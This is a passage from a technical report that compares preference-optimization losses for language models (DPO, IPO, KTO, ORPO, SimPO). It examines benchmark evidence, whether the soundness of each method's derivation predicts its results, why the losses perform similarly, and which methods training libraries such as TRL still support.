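SimPO's last place is stronger evidence of a bad setting than of a weakness in SimPO. It also shows how badly giving every method the same beta can distort a comparison, because DPO's beta multiplies a total over the whole answer, while SimPO's multiplies an average per token.

### Does SimPO win at 7 billion parameters?

The bad setting doesn't explain everything, because Li also used it for a 7-billion-parameter model, and SimPO came first. Li calls this a complete reversal of the ranking and attributes it to scale. Li scores GSM8K in two ways, and the choice between them is crucial. Strict scoring accepts only answers in the expected format, while flexible scoring takes a number from any suitable place in the output.

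| Method | 1.5B, strict | 7B, strict | 7B, flexible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31.2 | 75.8 | not reported |
| SFT | 54.4 | 76.4 | 80.3 |
| DPO | 49.1 | 83.9 | 85.0 |
| IPO | 52.2 | 81.4 | 83.1 |
| KTO | 51.2 | 80.2 | 82.5 |
| SimPO | 38.7 | 85.8 | 81.0 |

Under flexible scoring, SimPO falls from first to fourth, behind DPO, IPO and KTO. Li describes its answers as exceptionally well formatted because its strict score is 4.9 points higher than its flexible one. Alternatively, the model may often give the right answer in the right format and then keep writing. Flexible scoring in the standard evaluation software takes the last number in the output, so a number in the extra text can cause a correct answer to be marked wrong.

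Even the strict result has limited support. The 7-billion-parameter runs predate the bug fix, so the two seeds amount to one run of each method. SimPO led DPO by 2.0 points, but each score has a sampling error of about 1 point, not counting any variation in training.

Li also changed the training method with scale, training all the weights of the smaller models but using LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, for the largest. To separate the effects, Li tried LoRA on a 3-billion-parameter model and found almost no difference from full training. But in the original runs, two of the three pairs of scores matched to two decimal places, with SFT at 18.04% and SimPO at 6.90% under both forms of training. This could be a coincidence, or the same model could have been evaluated twice.

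The amount of training may also have differed. SFT on one GPU took 12 minutes for the 3-billion-parameter model and about 330 minutes for the 7-billion-parameter model. The larger model is little more than twice the size, and LoRA normally reduces the computation needed for training. Li doesn't explain why the time increased so much, so a longer run or more data could have contributed to the change in ranking.

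The 3-billion-parameter results show how misleading strict scoring can be. SFT raised the strict score from 10.7% to 18.0% but lowered the flexible score from 62.9% to 44.3%, so by the flexible measure it made the model much worse at finding the answer. DPO and SimPO lowered the flexible score even further.

Li also reports that, with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the methods trained on GSM8K differed by 19.3 points on GSM8K but by only 0.54 points on MATH, a set of harder competition problems. SimPO moved from last place on GSM8K to second on MATH, but this change could be due to chance, because each MATH score has a sampling error of about 0.6 points (5,000 questions, with scores near 27%). The small spread on MATH suggests that these runs mainly taught the models to do GSM8K problems in GSM8K's format. Scores on three general reasoning benchmarks also barely moved.

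Gorbatovski and colleagues' mathematics experiment also tested a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on GSM8K, so it is a useful check on Li's ranking. They started from the pretrained model rather than the Instruct version, trained on different problems and tuned each loss. DPO, IPO and SimPO ranked in the same order as in Li's flexible scores, so SimPO's first place in Li's ranking at this size probably reflects the strict scoring rule rather than better arithmetic.

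## Did the methods with sounder derivations rank higher?

Methods with sounder derivations did not consistently rank higher. Across seven published comparisons, the method with the sounder derivation scored higher in 25 pairs and lower in 31, with one tie. Small, reasonable changes to how the pairs are counted can reverse this result, so that the sounder method scores higher in most pairs. The soundness scores and counts were calculated for this report from published results, and these conclusions do not appear in any of the studies.

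### Scoring the derivations

The table applies the four checks on a derivation to each method as its authors first presented it.

| Check | IPO | DPO | KTO | ORPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The loss follows from a stated objective or preference model | yes | yes | partly | partly | partly |
| A proof shows that its minimum solves that objective | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| It keeps the reference policy | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
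| It uses the probability of the whole answer | yes | yes | yes | no | no |

On the first check, KTO gets partial credit because prospect theory gives only the general shape of its loss. ORPO gets partial credit for its SFT term, and SimPO for stating a preference model. I don't see a good reason to rank ORPO's or SimPO's partial derivation above the other, so the two are tied.

IPO and DPO both pass every check. I rank IPO first because it doesn't assume a formula linking preferences to rewards. Meng and colleagues, who had no reason to favour IPO, also describe it as "theoretically grounded" and mention that it avoids this assumption. But the ranking is close, because IPO's proof depends more on how the pairs were collected.

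The order is therefore IPO, DPO, KTO, and then ORPO and SimPO together.

### The tally

Nine of the ten possible pairs of methods differ in soundness. A pair counts as an agreement in a setting if the sounder method scored higher there.

Four of the seven settings are the starting points in the SimPO paper, scored by length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2. The other three are scored by accuracy on GSM8K: the Falcon2-11B experiment by Lahlou and colleagues, Li's comparison of 20 losses at 1.5 billion parameters, and Li's runs at 7 billion. The Falcon2 experiment didn't include SimPO and the 7-billion-parameter runs didn't include ORPO, so each has six pairs instead of nine.

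| Setting | Methods from best to worst | Agree | Disagree | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Base | SimPO, DPO, ORPO, KTO, IPO | 2 | 7 | 0 |
| Mistral-Instruct | SimPO, DPO, KTO and ORPO level, IPO | 2 | 6 | 1 |
| Llama-3-Base | SimPO, DPO, IPO, KTO, ORPO | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Llama-3-Instruct | SimPO, DPO, IPO, KTO, ORPO | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Falcon2-11B | DPO, IPO, ORPO, KTO | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | ORPO, IPO, KTO, DPO, SimPO | 5 | 4 | 0 |
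| Qwen2.5, 7B | SimPO, DPO, IPO, KTO | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Total | | 25 | 31 | 1 |

An ordinary significance test would be misleading because the pairs aren't independent. If IPO had scored 27% with Mistral-Instruct instead of 20.3%, the order within three pairs would have reversed and the total would be 28 to 28. Better tuning could quite possibly produce a gain of that size.

A fairer test compares this order with every other order the methods could have had. Five methods can be ranked in 60 ways with the last two tied. Judged by agreements minus disagreements, 38 of the other 59 orders fit the seven settings better than the soundness order does. So ranking the methods by soundness predicts the results no better than ranking them arbitrarily.

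The results are still fairly consistent across settings, but the order that fits them best isn't the order of soundness. Of the 60 orders, the best fit puts SimPO first, then DPO, then IPO, and then KTO and ORPO tied, with 44 agreements and 12 disagreements.

Most of the disagreements come from SimPO, which beat a sounder method in 15 of its 18 pairs, and DPO, which beat IPO in six of seven settings.

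### How much the answer depends on the choices

Each row of the next table makes one change to the original count, except where it states two.

| Change | Agree | Disagree | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | 31 | 1 |
| Rank DPO above IPO | 30 | 26 | 1 |
| Tie DPO and IPO | 24 | 25 | 1 |
| Leave out SimPO | 22 | 16 | 1 |
| Leave out SimPO and rank DPO above IPO | 27 | 11 | 1 |
| Rank SimPO above ORPO | 29 | 32 | 1 |
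| Rank SimPO above both KTO and ORPO | 33 | 28 | 1 |
| Leave out Li's SimPO runs | 22 | 28 | 1 |
| Use flexible scoring for Qwen2.5, 7B | 28 | 28 | 1 |
| Use Arena-Hard instead of AlpacaEval 2 | 26 | 31 | 0 |
| Count only gaps of at least 3 points | 12 | 22 | 0 |

The count of 27 to 11 is weaker evidence for soundness than it looks. It mostly shows that DPO was hard to beat, since 17 of the 27 agreements are wins for DPO. Among IPO, KTO and ORPO, the sounder method won ten times and lost eight, with one tie. If DPO was hard to beat because it passed the four checks, IPO should have been hard to beat too, but it had as many losses as wins against ORPO.

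SimPO's soundness ranking depends on how much credit we give to Çağatan and Akgün's later derivation of the method from an entropy objective. Someone who found the derivation convincing could rank SimPO above KTO, which has no such result, and most of the comparisons would then favour the sounder method. I think that is too generous, because the proof doesn't cover the whole of SimPO's loss. The proof could also change SimPO's soundness ranking without changing its existing scores, which fits poorly with the idea that soundness predicts performance.

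Li's SimPO runs are doubtful because their beta was very low. All three agreements that involve SimPO come from these runs, as do three disagreements. Those disagreements come from the 7-billion-parameter model and become agreements under flexible scoring, which makes the overall tally even.

The total also depends on which settings are included. Li trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model, on which IPO scored 34.50%, DPO 33.97%, KTO 33.81% and SimPO 26.08%. This order matches the order of soundness exactly, although DPO led KTO by just two questions out of 1,319. At 3 billion parameters, KTO scored 15.31%, DPO 14.44% and SimPO 6.90%. Including both sets of scores would change the total to 33 agreements and 32 disagreements, but five of the eight new agreements are comparisons with SimPO, which used the same doubtful beta.

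Switching from AlpacaEval 2 to Arena-Hard hardly changes the total number of pairs in which the sounder method scores higher, but it changes the counts for individual settings a lot. In the SimPO paper's Arena-Hard results for Mistral-Instruct, the method with the less sound derivation always scores higher. With Llama-3-Base, the method with the sounder derivation scores higher in six of the nine pairs.

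Many of the gaps are also too small to mean much. Of the 57 pairs, 23 differ by less than 3 points, and a single AlpacaEval 2 score has a standard deviation of over a point. In the other 34 pairs, the method with the sounder derivation scored higher in 12 and lower in 22, a worse record than in the full set. But half of those 34 pairs involve SimPO, and without them the sounder method scored higher in 9 and lower in 8.

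### Adding the better-tuned comparison

The four settings from the SimPO paper contribute 36 of the 57 pairs, and the researchers who ran them also developed SimPO. SimPO beat all three methods with sounder derivations in all four settings, which accounts for 12 of the 31 disagreements.

Gorbatovski and colleagues provide a useful check because they searched more widely for good DPO and IPO hyperparameters. They didn't test KTO, so each of their settings adds five pairs of methods. The chat rows in the table give length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, and the mathematics rows average six benchmarks.

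| Setting | IPO | DPO | ORPO | SimPO | Agree | Disagree | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat, Llama 3B | 11.24 | 11.43 | 10.67 | 10.56 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Chat, Llama 8B | 28.18 | 26.82 | 28.25 | 27.65 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Summaries, Llama 3B | 91.4 | 91.2 | 90.2 | 91.6 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Mathematics, Qwen 7B | 30.0 | 30.2 | 29.7 | 28.9 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Mathematics, Qwen 14B | 32.3 | 32.8 | 32.8 | 31.5 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

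Adding the chat and summarization results to the original seven settings gives 34 agreements and 37 disagreements. Adding the mathematics results brings both counts to 40, with two ties. Including the Mistral-7B chat experiment by Gorbatovski and colleagues, in which IPO came first, would put agreements slightly ahead, regardless of how the other three methods ranked among themselves.

This doesn't show that careful tuning reveals an advantage for sound derivations, because most of the gaps are tiny. In the 8-billion-parameter chat experiment, ORPO beat IPO by 0.07 points, and each score had a standard error of about 0.8, yet this counts as a full disagreement in the tally. If we average each method's three best configurations instead of using its single best, the tally for that experiment changes from 2–3 to 4–1.

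SimPO did worse here, beating a sounder method in only three of its ten pairs, compared with all twelve in its own paper. The evidence that less sound methods do better therefore comes largely from one research team's experiments with one method. ORPO's scores here come from a modified loss, so they aren't quite a test of the original method.

### Can soundness be put in one order?

One could object that ranking these derivations makes no sense. IPO assumes less than DPO about preferences but more about how the pairs were collected, and there is no common unit for comparing these assumptions. KTO is based on a theory of what people value, but has no proof about its optimum. SimPO now has something close to a proof, but its derivation gives no reason to keep the trained model near the starting model.

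Soundness can also depend on the data and the code. A score labelled "IPO" may come from pairs that weren't drawn independently, or from code that averages over tokens, and IPO's proof doesn't cover either case.

I think this objection is mostly right, so no single total deserves much weight. But part of the soundness ranking doesn't depend on weighing one strength against another. DPO and IPO do at least as well as ORPO and SimPO on every check in the first table, and better on most. In comparisons between these two groups, the sounder method won 10 pairs and lost 14 in the original seven settings. With the five added settings, it won 23, lost 20 and tied one.

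These totals combine different records against ORPO and SimPO. Across all twelve settings, DPO and IPO together won 14 comparisons with ORPO, lost seven and tied one, but they won only nine against SimPO and lost 13. In three of the five original settings that include both ORPO and SimPO, one of them came first and the other last. SimPO led ORPO by 9.8 points on Llama-3-Base and by 16.2 on Llama-3-Instruct, while ORPO led by 15.7 points in Li's 1.5-billion-parameter experiment. Differences in soundness can't explain these gaps, because the two methods fail the same checks and have the same soundness score.

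## Why do losses with such different derivations perform so alike?

In the tuned comparison by Gorbatovski and colleagues, DPO, IPO, SimPO and a two-stage ORPO finished within 1.4 points of one another on AlpacaEval 2 with an 8-billion-parameter model, despite their very different derivations.

Four explanations are plausible. The losses may be almost the same function once beta is tuned. Training may stop so far from each loss's minimum that it hardly matters where the minimum is. The data may limit all the methods equally. Or the scores may depend on a design choice that none of the papers used to justify its method. More than one of these explanations could be true, but the evidence for some is much better than for others.

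### Near the reference policy, the losses almost coincide

DPO, IPO and the earlier method SLiC all reduce a preference pair to one number, $h$, which is the chosen answer's log-ratio minus the rejected answer's. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Preference Optimization*, write all three losses as the average of $f(\beta h)$ and show that only the function $f$ differs:

| Method | $f(z)$ | Where statisticians already used it |
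|---|---|---|
| DPO | $\log(1+e^{-z})$ | logistic regression |
| SLiC | $\max(0,\, 1-z)$ | support vector machines |
| IPO | $(z-1)^2$ | least-squares classification |

Deciding which of two answers was preferred is a binary classification problem, so other classification losses can also serve as preference losses. Tang and colleagues list three that nobody had yet used this way.

They also prove that DPO's central equivalence holds for every $f$, so the policy that minimizes the loss is the one RLHF would reach with a reward model trained on the same $f$. Because every loss in the family has this property, it gives no reason to prefer one loss to another.

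Training starts at the reference policy, where $h$ is zero. Close to that point, a smooth $f$ is approximately

$$f(\beta h) \;\approx\; f(0) + f'(0)\,\beta h + \tfrac{1}{2} f''(0)\,\beta^2 h^2$$

Because $f'(0)$ is negative, the second term rewards the policy for raising the chosen answer's probability relative to the rejected one's. The third term grows with $h^2$ and penalizes movement away from the reference policy. Together, the terms give IPO's squared loss with beta multiplied by $f''(0)/|f'(0)|$.

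For DPO, $f'(0)$ is −1/2 and $f''(0)$ is 1/4, so the multiplier is one half. Tang and colleagues' beta for IPO is twice Azar and colleagues' $\tau$. DPO should therefore behave like IPO with a $\tau$ one quarter of DPO's beta. The two methods' optimal gaps for evenly split preferences differed by the same factor of four.

The approximation is good up to about $\beta h = 1$, where DPO's exact loss is 0.313 and the approximate loss is 0.318. It fails at $\beta h = 4$, where the exact loss has fallen to 0.018 but the approximate loss has risen back to 0.693, its value at $\beta h = 0$.

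With beta at 0.1, a pair reaches $\beta h = 1$ when its gap $h$ is 10. With beta at 0.003, DPO's best setting for the 8-billion-parameter chat model, the gap has to reach about 333. Tuning beta on chat data therefore moved DPO into the region where it is hard to distinguish from IPO.

We can roughly check the factor of four against the best settings that Gorbatovski and colleagues report. Their IPO formula uses Azar and colleagues' scale.

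| Setting | Best beta for DPO | Best setting for IPO | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Llama 3B | 0.05 | 0.005 | 10 |
| Chat, Llama 3B | 0.01 | 0.001 | 10 |
| Chat, Llama 8B | 0.003 | 0.001 | 3 |
| Chat, Mistral 7B | 0.005 | 0.001 | 5 |
| Mathematics, Qwen 7B | 0.1 | 0.05 | 2 |
| Mathematics, Qwen 14B | 0.05 | 0.005 | 10 |

DPO needed the larger value every time, by a factor of 5.6 on average (geometric mean). Neighbouring values in the search were up to five times apart, so observed ratios between 2 and 10 are consistent with a true ratio of 4. With these settings, DPO and IPO differed by at most 1.4 points on the Llama and Qwen models.

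Tang and colleagues ran their own test on summarization. They used an 11-billion-parameter preference model to relabel the training pairs and later to judge the results. They trained much smaller models with six losses and a wide range of betas, and measured each one every 2,000 steps. For every loss, the win rate rose and then fell as the policy's KL divergence from its starting point grew. The peaks had similar heights and came at similar divergences.

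The best beta was about 1 for the squared loss and about 10 for most of the others, though for DPO's loss the paper gives about 10 in one place and about 1 in another. The expansion correctly predicts that the squared loss needs a smaller beta than DPO's. But it wrongly predicts the same for the exponential loss, which has the same multiplier as the squared loss. The exponential loss worked best at a higher beta than the squared loss and behaved like DPO's.

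Tang and colleagues' other argument, about large gaps, accounts for the exponential loss better. The exponential and logistic losses keep falling as the gap widens, while the squared loss rises once the gap passes the target, so training narrows it again.

So theory did predict that there would be no ranking here. Tang and colleagues published their analysis together with their own experiments, so those experiments are weak confirmation. A year later, Gorbatovski and colleagues compared the losses on much larger models, and their results also matched the prediction.

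The prediction covers only losses that depend on the log-ratio gap, which excludes KTO, ORPO and SimPO. SimPO and ORPO also make the chosen answer more likely relative to the rejected one, but their preference terms don't pull the policy back towards the reference model. The expansion therefore explains why IPO ties with DPO but not why SimPO does.

### Training ends far from the optimum

The derivations mostly describe the policy that minimizes each loss. If training runs end far from any minimum, the differences between the minima may have little effect on the scores.

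In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) measured how often released models give the chosen answer a higher probability than the rejected one. They also calculated how often a model would do so if it had perfectly optimized its objective on those pairs, given the share of annotators who preferred each answer. This ideal figure depends on beta, so the table gives the median over a range of betas.

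| Model | Total probability: actual | Total probability: ideal | Average per token: actual | Average per token: ideal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B-DPO | 42% | 99% | 54% | 98% |
| Tülu-2-DPO-7B | 42% | 99% | 53% | 97% |
| Gemma-7B-IT | 40% | 93% | 54% | 73% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 40% | 99% | 53% | 97% |

Total probability favours short answers, which helps explain how a model can do worse than chance. But the per-token figures are barely above 50%.

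Part of the gap comes from differences in training data rather than a failure of optimization. The ideal model trained on the same pairs used in the test, whereas the developers of these four models used other preference data. More relevant here, Chen and colleagues found that DPO training rarely changed the order of two answers, so the reference model's probabilities largely determined which one the trained model ranked higher.

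Methods that start from the same SFT model and keep most of its rankings will produce similar models, even if their losses have different optima. Chen and colleagues also found that ranking accuracy and win rate rose together early in training, then moved in opposite directions once the model was far from the reference. So getting closer to the optimum on the training pairs might not have produced a better model.

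The guarantees also rely on assumptions that fail for several methods at once. DPO and IPO both need pairs that cover the possible answers and a network that can express the optimal policy. Gopalan and colleagues show that coverage alone isn't enough. In their three-answer example, the reference policy gives each answer a probability of one third, the best possible coverage, and DPO still moves away from the best answer.

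DPO's built-in restraint also differs from the intended KL penalty. Tang and colleagues show that the $h^2$ term restrains the policy only on answers in the dataset, whereas the KL penalty applies to answers the policy generates. In their summarization runs, the two changed together when beta was large, but less consistently when beta was small and the policy moved further from the reference model.

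If a shared flaw limits all these methods, repairing it should help more than switching losses. Gopalan and colleagues tried such a repair with AuxDPO, which adds an adjustable number to the implicit reward of every answer in the training data. These numbers let the method fit rewards that the network can't express, and a penalty is meant to stop them from changing which policy is best.

They compared it with DPO, IPO and DPO-Positive, a variant designed to stop chosen answers from becoming less likely. The table shows Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a test of about 12,000 difficult questions in many subjects. The model scored 25.4% before preference training.

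| Training data | DPO | IPO | DPO-Positive | AuxDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 27.1 | 31.7 | 32.6 | 39.3 |
| Pairs made from MMLU-Pro | 46.6 | 47.2 | 48.3 | 52.0 |

After training on UltraFeedback, AuxDPO beat DPO by 12 points, while IPO beat DPO by less than 5. DPO-Positive also beat DPO, which suggests that the falling probability of chosen answers does some harm.

However, AuxDPO's gain is weaker support for the theory than it looks. In theory, the extra numbers may vary only in ways that leave the optimal policy unchanged. Gopalan and colleagues note that a model usually has far more parameters than the dataset has answers. Enforcing the condition exactly would then generally set every extra number to zero, which gives ordinary DPO. The improvement must then come from enforcing the condition loosely, and the theory doesn't explain why that should help.

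### Changing the data moves scores more than changing the loss

In the same table, replacing UltraFeedback with pairs made from MMLU-Pro's own questions had a larger effect, raising accuracy by 13 to 20 points, depending on the method. With the better-matched data, DPO and IPO were only 0.6 points apart, well within sampling error for a test on the one-fifth of questions that Gopalan and colleagues held out.

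The training data could even determine whether DPO helped or harmed. The model's accuracy on history questions was 38.1% before DPO. It fell to 32.6% after DPO on UltraFeedback, but rose to 55.0% when DPO used the MMLU-Pro pairs instead.

Training on a benchmark's own kind of question unsurprisingly helps a lot, so a fairer test changes only the quality of the labels. When Meng and colleagues did this with Llama-3-Instruct, better labels improved DPO's score more than switching to SimPO did.

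The source of the answers also matters, and Tang and colleagues give a reason. If the policy generates the answers as it trains, the gradient of the $h^2$ penalty points in the same direction as the gradient of the KL divergence. With a fixed dataset, it generally doesn't. Generating fresh answers therefore restores the KL restraint in RLHF's objective, which no choice of $f$ can do on a fixed dataset. This fits Song and colleagues' finding that adding such sampling to DPO improved its summaries.

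Some evidence also suggests that data alone doesn't explain performance. Liu and colleagues found that training with modified losses on a fixed dataset could match training on fresh answers. The benefit of better data also depends on the loss, since Meng and colleagues' improved labels barely helped KTO.

Differences in training data explain why the same method scores so differently from one study to the next. They don't explain well why losses tie within a study, because a model could learn more from the same pairs under one loss than under another. In the comparison by Gorbatovski and colleagues, the four pointwise losses scored 5 to 7 points below the best pairwise loss, although all used the same data.

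### Pairwise losses can ignore the prompt

Gorbatovski and colleagues attribute that gap to the effect of shifting all the scores for one prompt together. Answers to some prompts score higher on average than answers to others. A prompt's average doesn't show which of its answers is better, so the researchers treat it as a prompt-specific bias.

Suppose training could add a small constant to the score of every answer to a prompt. The resulting change in the loss is proportional to

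$$G(x) = \sum_{y} \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial r(x,y)}$$

where $r(x,y)$ is the score and the sum covers that prompt's answers in the dataset. In a pairwise loss, the chosen and rejected answers contribute equal and opposite amounts, so $G(x)$ is always zero. In a pointwise loss, the contributions usually don't cancel.

If a chosen answer scores 3 and a rejected one scores 1, a logistic pairwise loss with beta at 1 pushes the first up and the second down with a force of 0.12 each. ASFT, the pointwise loss that uses log-odds, pushes the chosen answer up with a force of 0.05 and the rejected one down with a force of 0.73. Although the pair is already in the right order, ASFT pushes the rejected answer down almost as hard as the pairwise loss would if the rejected answer scored 2 higher than the chosen one. ASFT's two forces are equal only when the scores are equal and opposite, such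 as 1 and −1.

According to Gorbatovski and colleagues, a model trained with a pointwise loss therefore uses some of its capacity to remove the prompt's bias and has less left for pairs that are hard to rank. This should matter most on tasks of intermediate difficulty, because the model has enough capacity for both jobs on easy tasks and can do neither well on very hard ones.

The experiment testing this idea used tiny networks with one to eight hidden units. Each artificial prompt had two answers of different quality, and in one version of the data, both answers to half of the prompts received the same bonus. Without the bonus, all the losses ranked answers equally well at every network size. With it, the results for pairwise and pointwise losses overlapped at one hidden unit, the pairwise losses did clearly better at three, and their advantage disappeared above four. The pointwise losses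 also removed more of the prompt bias, as they should if the explanation is correct.

The evidence from language models is weaker. In the 8-billion-parameter chat models, differences between prompts accounted for more of the variation in scores under pairwise losses than under pointwise ones, as predicted. The results for the 3-billion-parameter models were mixed, even on summarization. One would expect a difference there, because the task is supposed to be easy enough that a model trained with a pointwise loss has the capacity to remove the bias.

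Gorbatovski and colleagues also judged difficulty partly from the results. They class chat as too hard for the 3-billion-parameter model and summarization as easy, but without an independent measure of difficulty, any tie between the two groups could be explained by calling the task too hard or too easy. On mathematics, the groups overlapped with the 7-billion-parameter model and separated with the 14-billion one, although the two SFT models' average scores differed by only 1.8 points. The algebra is solid and the toy experiment is well controlled, but this mechanism is still a reasonable hypothesis for the gap in real models.

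If this explanation is right, none of the four later papers used the choice that matters to explain why its loss should do well. Azar and colleagues argued for a bounded preference function in IPO, Hong and colleagues for odds in ORPO, and Meng and colleagues for a reward that matches generation in SimPO. Ethayarajh and colleagues presented KTO's separate scoring of answers as an advantage, because it lets KTO use unpaired data. KTO does subtract a reference point, but it estimates one value for a whole batch, so it can't cancel a bias that differs between prompts.

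DPO's derivation contains the relevant step, the subtraction that cancels $\beta \log Z(x)$. IPO, ORPO and SimPO kept this subtraction but changed or dropped much of the rest. On this account, they perform alike because they share the step that affects the scores most.

The subtraction also lets both answers become less likely together, a failure that DPO-Positive is designed to prevent.

### GAN losses as a precedent

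Something similar happened earlier in image generation. A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains one network to produce images and another to tell them from real ones. After the first GANs, researchers proposed many new losses, often supported by a mathematical argument about how to measure the distance between real and generated images.

Lucic, Kurach and colleagues (2017) compared the leading GAN variants in a large neutral study, *Are GANs Created Equal?* Most reached similar scores with enough tuning and random restarts, and none consistently beat the non-saturating GAN from the original GAN paper. Lucic and colleagues suggested that reported improvements might come from more computation and tuning rather than better algorithms. DPO is in a similar position. IPO, KTO, ORPO and SimPO all came later and have struggled to beat a properly tuned DPO by a clear margin.

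The comparison with GANs has two weaknesses. Lucic and colleagues repeated training from different random starting points, which most comparisons of preference methods haven't done, so the evidence for or against small differences between preference losses is weaker. GANs also usually start from random weights, whereas DPO and IPO start at the same reference policy, where their losses have nearly the same shape. This gives a mathematical reason to expect DPO and IPO to perform alike that doesn't apply to GANs.

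Some GAN design choices did matter. *StudioGAN* (2022), a benchmark published after the GAN study, covers seven network architectures and four adversarial losses, and found lasting differences between architectures. StyleGAN2 tended to produce more varied but lower-quality images than BigGAN, and was harder to train on datasets whose classes differ greatly.

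## Which variants did practitioners keep using, and for what reasons?

DPO is still the usual choice among the five methods, at least in open models. Practitioners still regularly use KTO for data that doesn't come in pairs, and IPO remains available as an option in DPO software. ORPO and SimPO are less established, although developers added SimPO's length normalization to DPO.

If well-tuned losses perform about equally, the choice between them depends on other things, such as cost, the form of the available data and the software's defaults.

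### Losses in named models

The table lists open models whose developers or close observers have described the preference training.

| Model | Developer | Date | Preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-Beta | Hugging Face | autumn 2023 | DPO |
| Tülu 2 | Allen Institute for AI | autumn 2023 | DPO |
| Llama 3 | Meta | 2024 | DPO |
| Zephyr 141B | Hugging Face | 2024 | ORPO |
| Tülu 3 | Allen Institute for AI | November 2024 | length-normalized DPO |
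| SmolLM3 | Hugging Face | July 2025 | DPO, reportedly an anchored variant |
| OLMo 3 | Allen Institute for AI | November 2025 | DPO |
| LFM2 | Liquid AI | November 2025 | length-normalized DPO |
| Nemotron 3 | NVIDIA | December 2025 | DPO combined with a pointwise loss |

Most of these entries come from Lambert, who worked on Tülu 3 and OLMo 3 but describes NVIDIA's and Liquid AI's models second-hand. The Llama 3 entry comes from the package page for *TRL*, Hugging Face's training library. The entries are prominent examples rather than a random sample, so the number of rows for each method doesn't measure its share of all models. The table also gives no evidence about closed models.

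The later entries do change the 2023 recipe, though. SmolLM3 reportedly used an anchored loss, which controls whether each answer's probability rises or falls, as well as the gap between the two answers. One such loss, APO-Zero, is KTO's loss with equal weights and the reference point fixed at zero. If SmolLM3 used APO-Zero, it is closer to KTO than its place under DPO suggests.

Nemotron 3 combines DPO, a pairwise loss, with Binary Classifier Optimization (BCO), a pointwise loss that trains the implicit reward to classify chosen answers as 1 and rejected answers as 0. NVIDIA used both losses in one offline stage, on data that a generative reward model had scored.

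Lambert gives reasons for only some uses of DPO. OLMo 3 and SmolLM3 applied it to reasoning traces after SFT to improve performance while keeping the pipeline simple. None of these reasons concerns the proof that minimizing the DPO loss solves the RLHF objective.

### What the main training library supports

Hugging Face's TRL library is a useful record of which methods people kept using, because its maintainers have to decide which ones are worth supporting. *TRL v1.0* (2026) reports 3 million downloads a month. Unsloth and Axolotl, two other popular training tools, build on TRL, so its defaults also reach people who never install it directly.

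TRL first added IPO and KTO as extra losses in its DPO trainer, according to Hugging Face's release notes *IPO & KTO & cDPO loss*. Version 0.8.2 added separate trainers for ORPO and CPO (*ORPO Trainer & Vision LLMs support for SFTTrainer, KTO fixes*). SimPO never got its own trainer, so users run it in the CPO trainer by choosing the SimPO loss and setting CPO's imitation term to zero.

Hugging Face later split the library into a stable part and an experimental part, and it promises to warn users of changes that would break their code only in the stable part. Hugging Face's *Releases* show that ORPO, CPO and KTO moved to the experimental part in version 0.26. When version 1.0 appeared on 31 March 2026, DPO was the only preference method with a stable trainer of its own.

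Hugging Face moved KTO from its experimental trainers back to its stable list between June and August 2026, while ORPO and CPO remained experimental. In the version 1.2 documentation for *KTO Trainer*, the maintainers had made KTO's return a high priority and planned to rewrite its code to match the core trainers.

(The version 1.2 documentation dates KTO's demotion to version 1.0 rather than 0.26. The likely explanation is that version 0.26 only started warning users about the move.)

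| Method | Where TRL offers it | Status in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | its own trainer, as the default loss | stable |
| IPO | an option in the DPO trainer | stable |
| Length-normalized DPO | an option in the DPO trainer | stable |
| KTO | its own trainer | stable again |
| ORPO | its own trainer | experimental |
| SimPO | an option in the CPO trainer | experimental |

Hugging Face promotes a method from experimental status when enough people use it to justify the work of maintaining it, and a method can also qualify by becoming easier to maintain. Experimental status therefore doesn't mean that a method performs poorly. Version 0.26 also demoted PPO and the online version of DPO.

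This criterion helps IPO because its loss is so similar to DPO's that supporting it takes only a few extra lines in an existing trainer, whereas ORPO's loss needs separate code. A method can therefore stay in the library because it is mathematically close to DPO, even if few people choose it.

People also tend to choose trainers classed as stable, and usage helps determine which trainers get that status. DPO had the advantage of arriving first. Hugging Face's DPO trainer now offers 15 loss settings, including plain SFT, up from seven in 2024 according to Lambert's newsletter, Interconnects. The added settings made alternatives easier to try, but the default is still the original 2023 loss.

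Other libraries show a similar pattern. In March 2026, Hugging Face compared TRL with eight of them and found that four offered DPO. OpenRLHF and torchtune offered only DPO, while LLaMA-Factory also offered KTO and ORPO, using TRL's code, and OAT also offered IPO and SimPO. The comparison was meant to show how TRL compared with its competitors, so it may have missed some of their features. The *RLHF* documentation for Swift, which was not in the comparison, covers DPO, ORPO, CPO and SimPO.

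The download figures cover each library as a whole, include automated installations, and don't show which trainer a user ran, so they don't measure how many practitioners chose a particular method.

### Length normalization after SimPO

The clearest case of an idea outliving its method is length normalization. Hugging Face's DPO trainer has a setting called `sigmoid_norm`, which it credits to the SimPO paper. It keeps DPO's reference policy but divides each log-ratio by the number of tokens in the answer:

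$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(r_w/n_w - r_l/n_l)\big)\Big]$$

Here $r_w$ and $r_l$ are the log-ratios of the chosen and rejected answers, and $n_w$ and $n_l$ are their lengths in tokens.

Length-normalized DPO takes from SimPO the averaging of log-probabilities over tokens, but it keeps the reference model and omits SimPO's margin. Tülu 3 chose it after comparing it with SimPO and standard DPO. Liquid AI used it for LFM2 a year later, on what Lambert calls "semi-online" data.

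Adding the normalization also means changing beta. In the worked pair from earlier, normalization shrinks the gap between the log-ratios from 1 to 0.075, so beta has to rise from 0.1 to about 1.3 to have the same effect. With two answers of 200 tokens each, beta would have to rise 200-fold.

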